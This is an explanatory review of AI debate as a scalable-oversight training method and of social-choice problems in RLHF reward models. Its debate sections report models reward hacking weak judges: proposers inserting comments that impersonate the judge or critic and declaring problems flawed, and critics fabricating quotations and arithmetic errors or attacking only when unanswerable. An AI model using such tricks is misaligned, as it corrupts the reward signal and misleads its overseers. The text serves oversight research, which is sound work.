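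Debate improved accuracy the most, compared with a judge working alone, when the debaters knew something the judge didn't and could prove it with a genuine quote. People in the study by Carro and colleagues also lacked information but couldn't verify what the debaters told them. Their accuracy was 58%, compared with 88% for people whose debaters could provide genuine quotes. The tasks and debaters also differed, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

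When the judge lacks ability rather than information, a critic can help a lot if it notices errors the judge would miss. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that a single critique is enough. A critic no better than the judge adds nothing, and a long argument can make the judge less accurate.

None of the studies in the table tests people on work that they can see in full but don't have the skill to check. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for that situation, and the students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues were in it. The debates in the table's studies were also free-form, meaning that debaters could organise their arguments however they liked, so they provide little evidence about protocols in which one player must split a claim and the other must dispute a part. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues,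 2026) examines free-form debate specifically.

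## Whether debate training gives a better model

After debate training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer, so the test of the method is proposer accuracy, which is how often the proposer's answers are correct.

A judge's accuracy on finished debates is not enough to tell whether debate training gives a better model. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 85% of existing solutions. Training will steer the policy towards the kinds of wrong solution that this judge accepts, so the judge's accuracy may soon fall, as happens when a policy overoptimises a learned reward. But a judge that makes many mistakes can still improve the policy, as long as correct solutions receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones.

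### Training debaters on hidden stories

Anthropic (2023) investigated whether models as capable as Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. That project trained models to debate but found no significant rise in judge accuracy, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). The 2024 paper reported the first such rise.

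Arnesen and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Without this fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the correct answer only half the time. The debaters first learned to imitate existing transcripts. They then wrote two versions of each speech and learned, through a variant of DPO, to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in their side.

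The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against models from other stages of training, while the model that had only imitated transcripts won 31%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained model debated each other than when two copies of the imitation-only model did. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but did not make the judge more accurate when judging them.

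The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the earlier model, while the trained consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself more. Debaters who did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had never trained against (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks specific to the training judge.

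Most of debate's advantage over a single consultancy seems to have come from the judge seeing a case for each answer, with rebuttals adding little. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time after a single consultancy, 75% after reading two opposing consultancies side by side, and 77% after a debate.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater its answer, so training could not teach a debater to choose the correct one. Their experiment shows that training debaters to win can make debates more informative to a judge, but it doesn't measure proposer accuracy.

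### Google DeepMind's comparison

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a training experiment that did measure it. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers trained on half of the questions and validated on the other half. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation questions on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

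The experiment compared three sources of reward. In direct judging, the judge read the proposer's solution, and the proposer's reward was the share of eight verdicts that favoured it. In debate, the judge also read a critique, and the critic received the rest of the reward. The same model was prompted to act as both proposer and critic, and it learned from both roles. The third source was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used as an approximate upper limit.

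| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation questions | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues express debate's gain as a share of the gap between direct judging and RLVR. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

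Debate produced about two more correct answers per hundred questions. The share of the gap this closes depends heavily on the single RLVR run. If RLVR's real peak were at the lower end of its interval, the same improvement would close about 66% of the gap.

Accuracy after the peak matters more to a developer. With the judge alone, accuracy declined as training continued, while with debate it stayed near its highest level. The table therefore makes direct judging look better than it would be in practice, because finding its peak required the answer key. A developer without one could easily train past the peak and get a model that scores below 72.6%.

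The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. They treated several attempts at the same question as independent, although attempts at a hard question tend to all fail. The four debate runs also weren't exact repeats. Three used different word limits and the fourth used a different prompt, but all four behaved similarly.

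Debate also trained the proposer more slowly than direct judging did. Its learning rate was a quarter as high, to keep the two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. This slower training, rather than the critic's objections, could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but it doesn't so easily explain the higher peak. A direct-judging run at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic.

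### Whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the correct ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The invented figures below show how the score changes when a proposer or a critic learns to fool the judge. In each row, 70 of 100 solutions are correct.

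| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 81% | 0.53 |
| The proposer has learned to fool the judge | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 74% | 0.29 |
| The critic has learned to fool the judge | 28 of 70 | 4 of 30 | 54% | 0.26 |

Accuracy falls by only seven points in the second row because most solutions are correct and the judge now accepts nearly everything, but MCC drops by almost half. MCC also drops when the judge rejects too many solutions, so a drop can indicate exploitation by either player.

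Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. The MCC could also fall because the policy has improved at mathematics and its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. With direct judging, however, the proposer's accuracy also fell while its reward kept rising, so better mathematics cannot fully explain the fall in MCC. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer.

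The solutions contained plain signs of hacking. Under direct judging, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

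The proposer trained by debate did not develop the impersonation habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Its critic mainly learned to point out steps that the solution had actually skipped and to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won the critic a few of the eight verdicts, but rarely a majority.

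Kenton and colleagues matched players from slightly earlier and later stages of training to check for the cycling that Irving and colleagues had described. They saw no clear cycling. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for the first 40%, after which neither clearly improved relative to the other.

### Weaker judges and dishonest players

Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words so that it would depend more on the debaters. They then added a version in which the proposer answered the critique before the judge decided.

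With this weaker judge, both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critique. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, a rebuttal had given no advantage.

Adding a rebuttal did not make the players behave better. The critic facing the weaker judge invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer used bold type, capitals and accusations in its rebuttal. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal than after a critique alone, and the proposer's first answers were better. If the developer discards everything after the first answer, rude and even false later turns may be tolerable, but only while they don't mislead the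 judge too often.

The researchers also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer given normal instructions. This happened with and without a critic, because in both cases the judge rewarded enough correct answers to make solving the problem the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a goal acquired through training may be harder to remove than an instruction in the prompt.

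When the critic was told to mislead the weaker judge, training did not correct this behavior. The critic kept making up arithmetic errors, and the judge believed many of them. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in an ordinary debate.

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for classifying them, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Knowing the right answer was therefore not enough, perhaps because the judge stuck too firmly to its first impression or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

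The judge's instructions may have made persuasion harder, because they required the judge to rule on the final answer regardless of the quality of the reasoning. A critic that exposes a faulty step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, so the judge may still have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Choosing between two answers

Direct judging is RLAIF, and it differs from RLHF in scoring one solution at a time instead of comparing solutions, as well as in using an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tried a setup closer to RLHF, in which the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. The researchers had hoped that putting a correct solution next to a wrong one would make the error easier to see, but the policy hacked this reward faster than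 it hacked the reward from direct judging.

Comparing two answers does not by itself keep a judge from rewarding a wrong one. If both are wrong, one still earns the full reward, and the policy learns from whatever made that answer look better. Human raters also have to choose between two wrong answers when they have no option to reject both.

The result is much weaker evidence about how quickly a policy would exploit human labels. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model scores new answers one at a time, whereas here a language model chose between two answers throughout training. People may fall for different tricks than a model judge does, and fresh human comparisons could correct some of the reward model's errors. The test was also preliminary. It used the full set of questions, with none held out for validation, and the researchers did not study the resulting solutions in detail. The result is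 a reason to be wary of paired comparisons by a weak model judge, but the test did not compare debate with RLHF.

### A critic that learned to bluff

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with another 2026 experiment, in which Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the judge was a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the proposer became more accurate than one trained by direct judging, but less accurate than one trained by RLVR. When the judge was as capable as the policy, the methods reached similar accuracy, because that judge had recognised nearly every correct solution from the start.

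The judge became worse even as the proposer improved. The critic learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the weak judge began to reject many correct ones. In a version with four turns, the critic learned to agree with the solution in its first critique, then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

A proposer can learn even from a judge who is being fooled, as the last row of the invented table above shows. Correct solutions win only 40% of the time in that row, but wrong ones win just 13%, so training can still favour correct solutions. Spurious attacks that hurt all solutions alike mostly lower the reward and weaken the training signal. A proposer's tricks are more dangerous because they raise the reward for wrong solutions, and can make fooling the judge more rewarding than solving the problem.

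Debate training can tolerate only so much spurious criticism. When Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of critiques in preliminary runs, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate. They report in their post on the experiment that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If nearly every solution loses, the few that win may do so for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

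Kenton and colleagues prevented this collapse with word limits, and peak accuracy was similar at every limit they tried. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers expect a critic to hack the judge unless the designer restricts it.

The evidence from Wells and colleagues is weaker than Google DeepMind's. Their main comparison used one run of each method, and they had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for direct judging. Their study is better evidence of how a critic can misbehave than of how much debate improves a proposer.

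### Selecting debates instead of training on them

Training runs are expensive to repeat, so researchers at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used best-of-N selection instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. After each exchange, a weaker model estimated the chance that the proposer was right. The researchers could use the same set of exchanges to simulate strong or weak selection of either player.

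An invented example shows the difference between adding a critic and optimising one. Suppose three critics attack each of two solutions, and the judge gives these scores:

| | Judge's scores after the three critiques | Average | Score after the strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Solution B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The proposer does best to choose A against an ordinary critic, but B against a critic optimised to win. Switching to B is an improvement if the critique that reduced A's score to 0.2 identified a real error, but not if it was persuasive and wrong.

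The main experiment used 28 questions from three sets with checkable answers: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic counteracted the judge's errors on the programming problems and the theorems. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on the theorems.

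The extra text did not account for all of these gains. The researchers let the proposer think longer, so that it used as many tokens as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the theorems.

The researchers detected no gain in average accuracy from optimising the critic rather than just adding one. In a follow-up, they found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Results varied between individual questions. On some programming problems, a stronger critic computed an input on which the program failed, and the judge found this decisive. On another, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and optimising the critic made the result worse.

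This result comes from so few questions that it is weak evidence that training a critic is useless. Arcadia Alignment treats the matter as open because the estimates became noisier as selection became stronger, which could have hidden a small benefit.

### Why the results differ

According to all three projects, a critic can help a proposer learn from a weak judge, but the projects differ on whether the judge stays reliable during training and whether the critic has to learn.

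| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N selection |
| Critic's length | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens per turn | One to three paragraphs |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal | Critic | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal |
| Judge with a critic | Stable for much longer than without one | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Less vulnerable on two of three tasks |
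| Effect of optimising the critic | Seemed necessary in preliminary tests | Produced spurious attacks | No average gain detected |

Word limits are the best-supported explanation for why the judges behaved differently. When Kenton and colleagues removed the limit, a critic took over the game, so their models could also produce the failure that Wells and colleagues found. The critics in Wells and colleagues' experiment had room for several hundred words.

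The order of turns probably mattered too. A critic that speaks last can make an accusation that nobody answers, and it needs the last word for the trick of agreeing first and attacking later. But the critic also spoke last in the main debates at Google DeepMind, where the judge stayed stable, so speaking last cannot have caused the failure alone. In the tests with a weakened judge, giving the proposer the last word made the judge more reliable.

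Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the task. They say the policy used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why that team shortened the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, an honest critic has few errors to report, so a critic can usually win only by finding fault with correct work. On the harder questions used at Google DeepMind, around a third of the early solutions were wrong, so critics could win more often by finding real errors. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has varied the difficulty while keeping the models, turns and word limits the same.

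The judges differed as well. Bluffs and fabricated quotations also misled the Google DeepMind judge when its reasoning was turned off. A capable judge and a short critique may each reduce the problem, so the stable result could depend on both.

Differences in the amount and kind of optimisation most likely explain the disagreement about training the critic. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, the proposer selected the best of at most 20 solutions to each question and could not carry a trick from one question to the next. With reinforcement learning, a proposer can learn a phrase that sways the judge on every question and use it thousands of times. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on only a fifth of their questions. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to new questions more readily than skill at mathematics did. A critic that learns during training could respond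 to such a trick, which a fixed critic might keep missing.

Evidence on fixed critics is still scarce. Kenton and colleagues report that debates with fixed critics from outside models did no better than direct judging, but those runs were preliminary. In *RLAC*, Wu (2026) trained a generator and a critic together on factual writing and code, and found that learning critics outperformed fixed ones. The critic had to name a specific fact the output got wrong or a test it would fail, and it earned nothing unless an external check confirmed the objection. The result supports training a critic when something can verify its objections, but it doesn't show that training helps when the critic only has to persuade.

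### Cost and the lack of human judges

Debate takes more compute to train than direct judging. Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps to reach peak accuracy with debate, and the model also had to produce critiques at every step. Because the same model solved problems and wrote critiques, learning to criticise might have interfered with learning to solve problems. Using a separate model for each role would avoid this but double the memory needed for the models.

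All the proposer-accuracy results come from tasks with checkable answers. On open-ended work, the judge may find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones, so the gains could disappear. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models on such tasks and estimating the true quality of the answers with a much stronger model that is not used in training. This would extend the test beyond mathematics, but it would not reveal errors that the stronger model shares with the training judge.

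No published experiment appears to have trained a proposer on people's verdicts on debates and compared it with a model trained with RLHF. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* discusses three studies that trained debaters, all with models as judges.

This is partly because training requires so many verdicts. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates per training step, so 100 steps would need 51,200 verdicts. At five minutes each, a person would need more than 4,200 hours to judge one run. It would be more practical to train the debaters with a judge model that was itself trained on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did. People could then judge debates from late in training, when the debaters have had time to learn the judge model's weaknesses.

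## Goals on which people disagree

Each mathematics problem in Google DeepMind's experiment had one right answer, so a judge who knew enough mathematics could have settled every debate. But knowledge cannot settle every dispute. Suppose a town council asks an AI model whether to close the main street to cars. A good debate might help the council predict whether traffic would move to the side streets. However, two councillors who agree on every prediction can still disagree about whether a quieter street is worth a longer drive. We can learn little from experiments on judge accuracy about how to handle that disagreement, because neither councillor is making an error that an experimenter could count.

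Comparisons alone may not reveal that people want different things. If half the people choose one answer and half choose the other, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two groups with strong and opposite views. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. Standard RLHF treats the disagreement as noise around a shared preference, but Halpern and colleagues treat it as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision.

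### What one reward model does with pooled comparisons

Suppose people compare three answers to a request for feedback on a business plan. Answer A is blunt, B is gentle, and C is B with typing errors. Slightly more than half of the people, 51%, like blunt feedback and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 49% like gentle feedback and rank them B, C, A. If every pair is equally common in the data, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula gives these results, with A's reward set to zero:

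| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average share of wins | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| B (gentle) | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C (gentle, with errors) | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, yet B gets the highest reward. The reward model can fit B's one-sided win over C only by raising B's reward and lowering C's, which also lifts B above A. The learned rewards imply that people choose B over A 67% of the time, but they actually do so only 49% of the time. Training on these rewards magnifies the gap. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.1, the best policy gives B 99.9% of the time.

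Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general. If there are unlimited comparisons, every pair is compared equally often and each answer has its own score, a reward model ranks answers by their average share of wins. This ranking is the same as that of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last.

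The result depends on which answers people compare. Without C, A would have won with 51%. Adding C, a worse copy of B, changed the winner, although nobody changed their mind about A and B. Social choice theorists call B and C *clones* because everyone who prefers one to A also prefers the other to A. Clones are common in RLHF because language models often express the same answer in several ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Its guarantee assumes that small changes to an answer have little effect on people's choices, so it would not cover this example, where everyone notices the typing errors.

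A routine step in preparing the data can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now gets the highest reward. An engineer may use majority labels only to remove noise, but this in effect changes the voting rule.

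It isn't obvious that A should win, since nearly half of the people like it least, while B is everyone's first or second choice. The Borda count favours compromises like B, and its critics complain that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Which answer is better depends partly on how much each group minds getting the other kind of feedback, which the rankings don't record.

### Differences that the data leave out

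Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes the chatbot slightly better for most users but much worse for students who need the money.

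Suppose including the information makes 80% of customers worse off by one point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. The average customer gains 3.2 points, but four comparisons in five favour leaving the information out. A reward model that received each customer's income as an input could learn to reward mentioning the grant to those who need it. Without that input, it has to give an answer the same score for every customer.

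Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Ordinary reward models rank answers correctly in some cases, such as when the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer. That assumption is reasonable for careless errors, but not for a grant that matters only to some students. Giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

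### Reporting the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer for reasons missing from the data.

They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward models were not given the instruction that applied to each comparison. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often each model's scores matched people's judgments of which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

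| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. Predicting a range did not help by itself. The experiment tested only the reward models' choices and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

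This kind of caution works better for harmful answers than for the grant. In the example above, most customers lose a point when the chatbot mentions the grant and lose nothing when it doesn't, so a chatbot that ranked answers by their worst results would still leave it out. A developer can use the spread to notice that people disagree, but still has to find out why and decide what to do.

### Choosing a voting rule openly

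*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding an explicit vote to RLHF. Several people rank the answers to each prompt, a voting rule combines their rankings into one, and the reward model is trained on the combined ranking. This requires more human work per prompt, but it lets anyone see which rule the developer chose and argue for another.

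The choice can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under the Borda count with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses the majority vote between each pair of options. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To break this cycle, the narrowest win, A's over B, is dropped, so B comes first.

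No rule for combining people's rankings avoids every objection. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow listed several requirements for combining any set of rankings into a consistent collective one. For example, if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking should put A above B, and the order of A and B should not depend on what people think of C. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all his requirements make one voter a dictator. The Borda count does not meet the requirement about C, which is why typing errors in a gentle answer could make a blunt one lose.

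Voters may also lie. If the 51% who prefer blunt feedback pretend to like B least, A wins with an average share of 51%, while C gets 50% and B only 49%. Evaluators can manipulate numerical ratings too. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, but two others give it 6. By giving it 0, the evaluator lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6, so it resists this kind of manipulation. But every reasonable rule for choosing among ranked options sometimes rewards dishonest votes.

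A reward model trained on the result of a vote may not follow the voting rule faithfully, because it scores every answer with the same network. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that some reward models of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even if everyone agrees which is better. The proof constructs special cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

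Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy to produce answers that people prefer as often as possible to those of the strongest rival policy. It does not give each answer a score. In the feedback example, it would choose A. When majority preferences form a cycle, so that each answer loses to another, it chooses among several answers at random.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Gölz and colleagues proved that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average benefit when each person makes one comparison. When people's choices respond sharply to differences in benefit, the worst-case ratio between the best answer's benefit and the chosen answer's is at least about twice as large for an ordinary reward model as for this method. The guarantee is useful to a developer who wants to maximise average benefit, but it doesn't help the 49% who would get the feedback they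 like least.

### Separate models for separate groups

A developer could also train one reward model for people who like blunt feedback and another for people who like gentle feedback. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group people by demographics or by the pattern of their choices. They also describe a way to fit a small set of reward models, without grouping people, so that the models' combined choices match those of the whole population. Two models, with weights of 51% and 49%, would reproduce the feedback data exactly. The system could then show users both kinds of answer, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random.

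Separate models need enough data about each group, and a model tailored to one person can narrow what that person reads and reinforce their existing views. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another. Separate models can give each person the style of feedback they prefer, but some decisions have a single outcome for everyone, such as whether a town closes its main street.

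### What debate adds

A debate can bring up facts and consequences that a judge would otherwise miss. A student from a wealthy family might prefer a shorter answer that leaves out the Pell Grant because she hasn't considered who else uses the chatbot. A debater could point out that some students cannot afford college without the grant, and she might change her verdict. If she already knows this and still prefers the shorter answer, her verdict depends on her own values, and the debate has no factual mistake to correct.

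Debate also needs a way to combine verdicts from different judges. Suppose the arguments about blunt and gentle feedback change nobody's ranking, and each debate has a judge picked at random from the same population. In the original game, where both debaters propose an answer, A wins 51% of the time against either alternative, so both debaters will learn to propose A, as in Nash learning. In a version where a single proposer needs the judge to accept its answer, the result depends on which answers people find acceptable. If everyone accepts their top two choices, judges always accept B but accept A only 51% of the time. Changing from RLHF to debate, or from one kind of debate to another, can therefore change the trained model's answer even when everyone's preferences stay the same.

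*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that debate could amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to reconsider might reach a fairer verdict once a debater points out the bias, but one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward debaters for encouraging it. The article suggests, only as an intuition, that debate might work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it.

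It also proposes a way to test for bias when nobody knows the right decision. In an earlier study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving some applicants White-sounding names and others African American-sounding names. Otherwise identical résumés received different response rates. Researchers could add a short debate about each résumé and see whether the gap shrinks. They would not need to know which applicants deserved the job, because most people agree that the name should not matter.

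### Debates on contested claims

People often accept a weak argument because they already believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call *belief bias*. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested whether debate helps judges who have strong prior beliefs. The researchers surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks.

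Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then read three rounds of either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or an assigned consultancy with one copy. The models could cite relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
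|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper emphasises that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, although the second difference was not statistically significant. Debate helped both groups about equally, improving their accuracy by about seven points. The gap came from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges.

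These results are encouraging for debates about contested facts. They are weaker evidence that debate overcomes belief bias, because the two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates. Judges' general views of COVID-19 apparently had little effect on how many of these claims they got wrong, so debate had little such bias to correct. A harder test would use claims on which the two groups differ widely before the debates. Every claim also had a known answer, so the study didn't test what debate does when people agree on the facts but want different things.

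Conitzer and colleagues also propose predicting how each member of a representative population would rate an answer, then combining the predictions. The study gives a reason for caution about this too. GPT-4o judged the same claims with and without a description of a human judge's background and beliefs. In consultancies, the description raised its agreement with that person's verdicts from 52.2% to 64.7%. In debates it did not raise agreement, which was 67.9% without the description and 66.1% with it. Even with the description, GPT-4o disagreed with the person about a third of the time. A model trained on each person's past ratings might do better.

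### Informing a judge or pushing one

One advantage of comparisons is that nobody argues with the person before they choose. Comparisons are also quick, so a developer can ask many kinds of people. Judging debates takes longer, and if a developer saves time by using fewer judges, the result will depend more on each judge's values.

A comparison doesn't record why someone chose one answer over another. One person may choose blunt feedback because she likes it, and another because he mistakenly thinks it is the only kind that helps people improve. RLHF counts both choices equally. A debate could correct his mistake and leave her preference alone, so their choices after the debate would better reflect what they both want.

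A debate could also change her preference by making gentle people sound weak. Experimenters can test whether a debate about a factual claim informed the judges by checking whether they became more accurate, but they have no such check for a question of values. A changed verdict looks the same whether the judge learned something or gave in to pressure. Even a truthful debater can steer a judge by choosing which facts to mention. The debater model's own leanings may also matter, since Carro and colleagues found that models argued more persuasively for their own side of moral dilemmas.

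*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects some disagreements to remain however carefully people reflect. When a decision depends on one, the paper suggests that an AI system should choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people discuss it further. It argues that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, though perhaps not the best choice. That is plausible for the town council, which can leave the street open for another year while it deliberates. It is less plausible for the college chatbot, because a student who never hears about the Pell Grant may miss the deadline to apply.

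## Choosing and testing the feedback for a given goal

After deciding whose verdicts should count, a developer has to choose how to collect them. Debate takes a lot of time, and an argument can mislead a judge who would have done well without it. A sensible order is to let a program check whatever it can, measure how well people judge the rest without help, and add help such as debate only for the kinds of work they misjudge.

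Most goals include something a program can check. For a research summary, a program can confirm that every quotation appears in the cited paper, though no program can decide whether the summary is fair. RLVR can train the model on the quotations, which leaves the judges with less to check. The developer should also test the checker on some wrong outputs, because the model will learn to produce any kind of wrong output that the checker accepts.

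### Finding cases with known answers

A developer needs cases with known verdicts to measure judges. Leike describes four ways to get them. The developer can run the output and see what happens, as with a program, or pay a better expert for a verdict. When neither is possible, someone can deliberately damage an output. Nobody needs to know how good the original was, because the damaged copy is almost certainly worse. The developer can also train a model to plant flaws that are as subtle and serious as possible.

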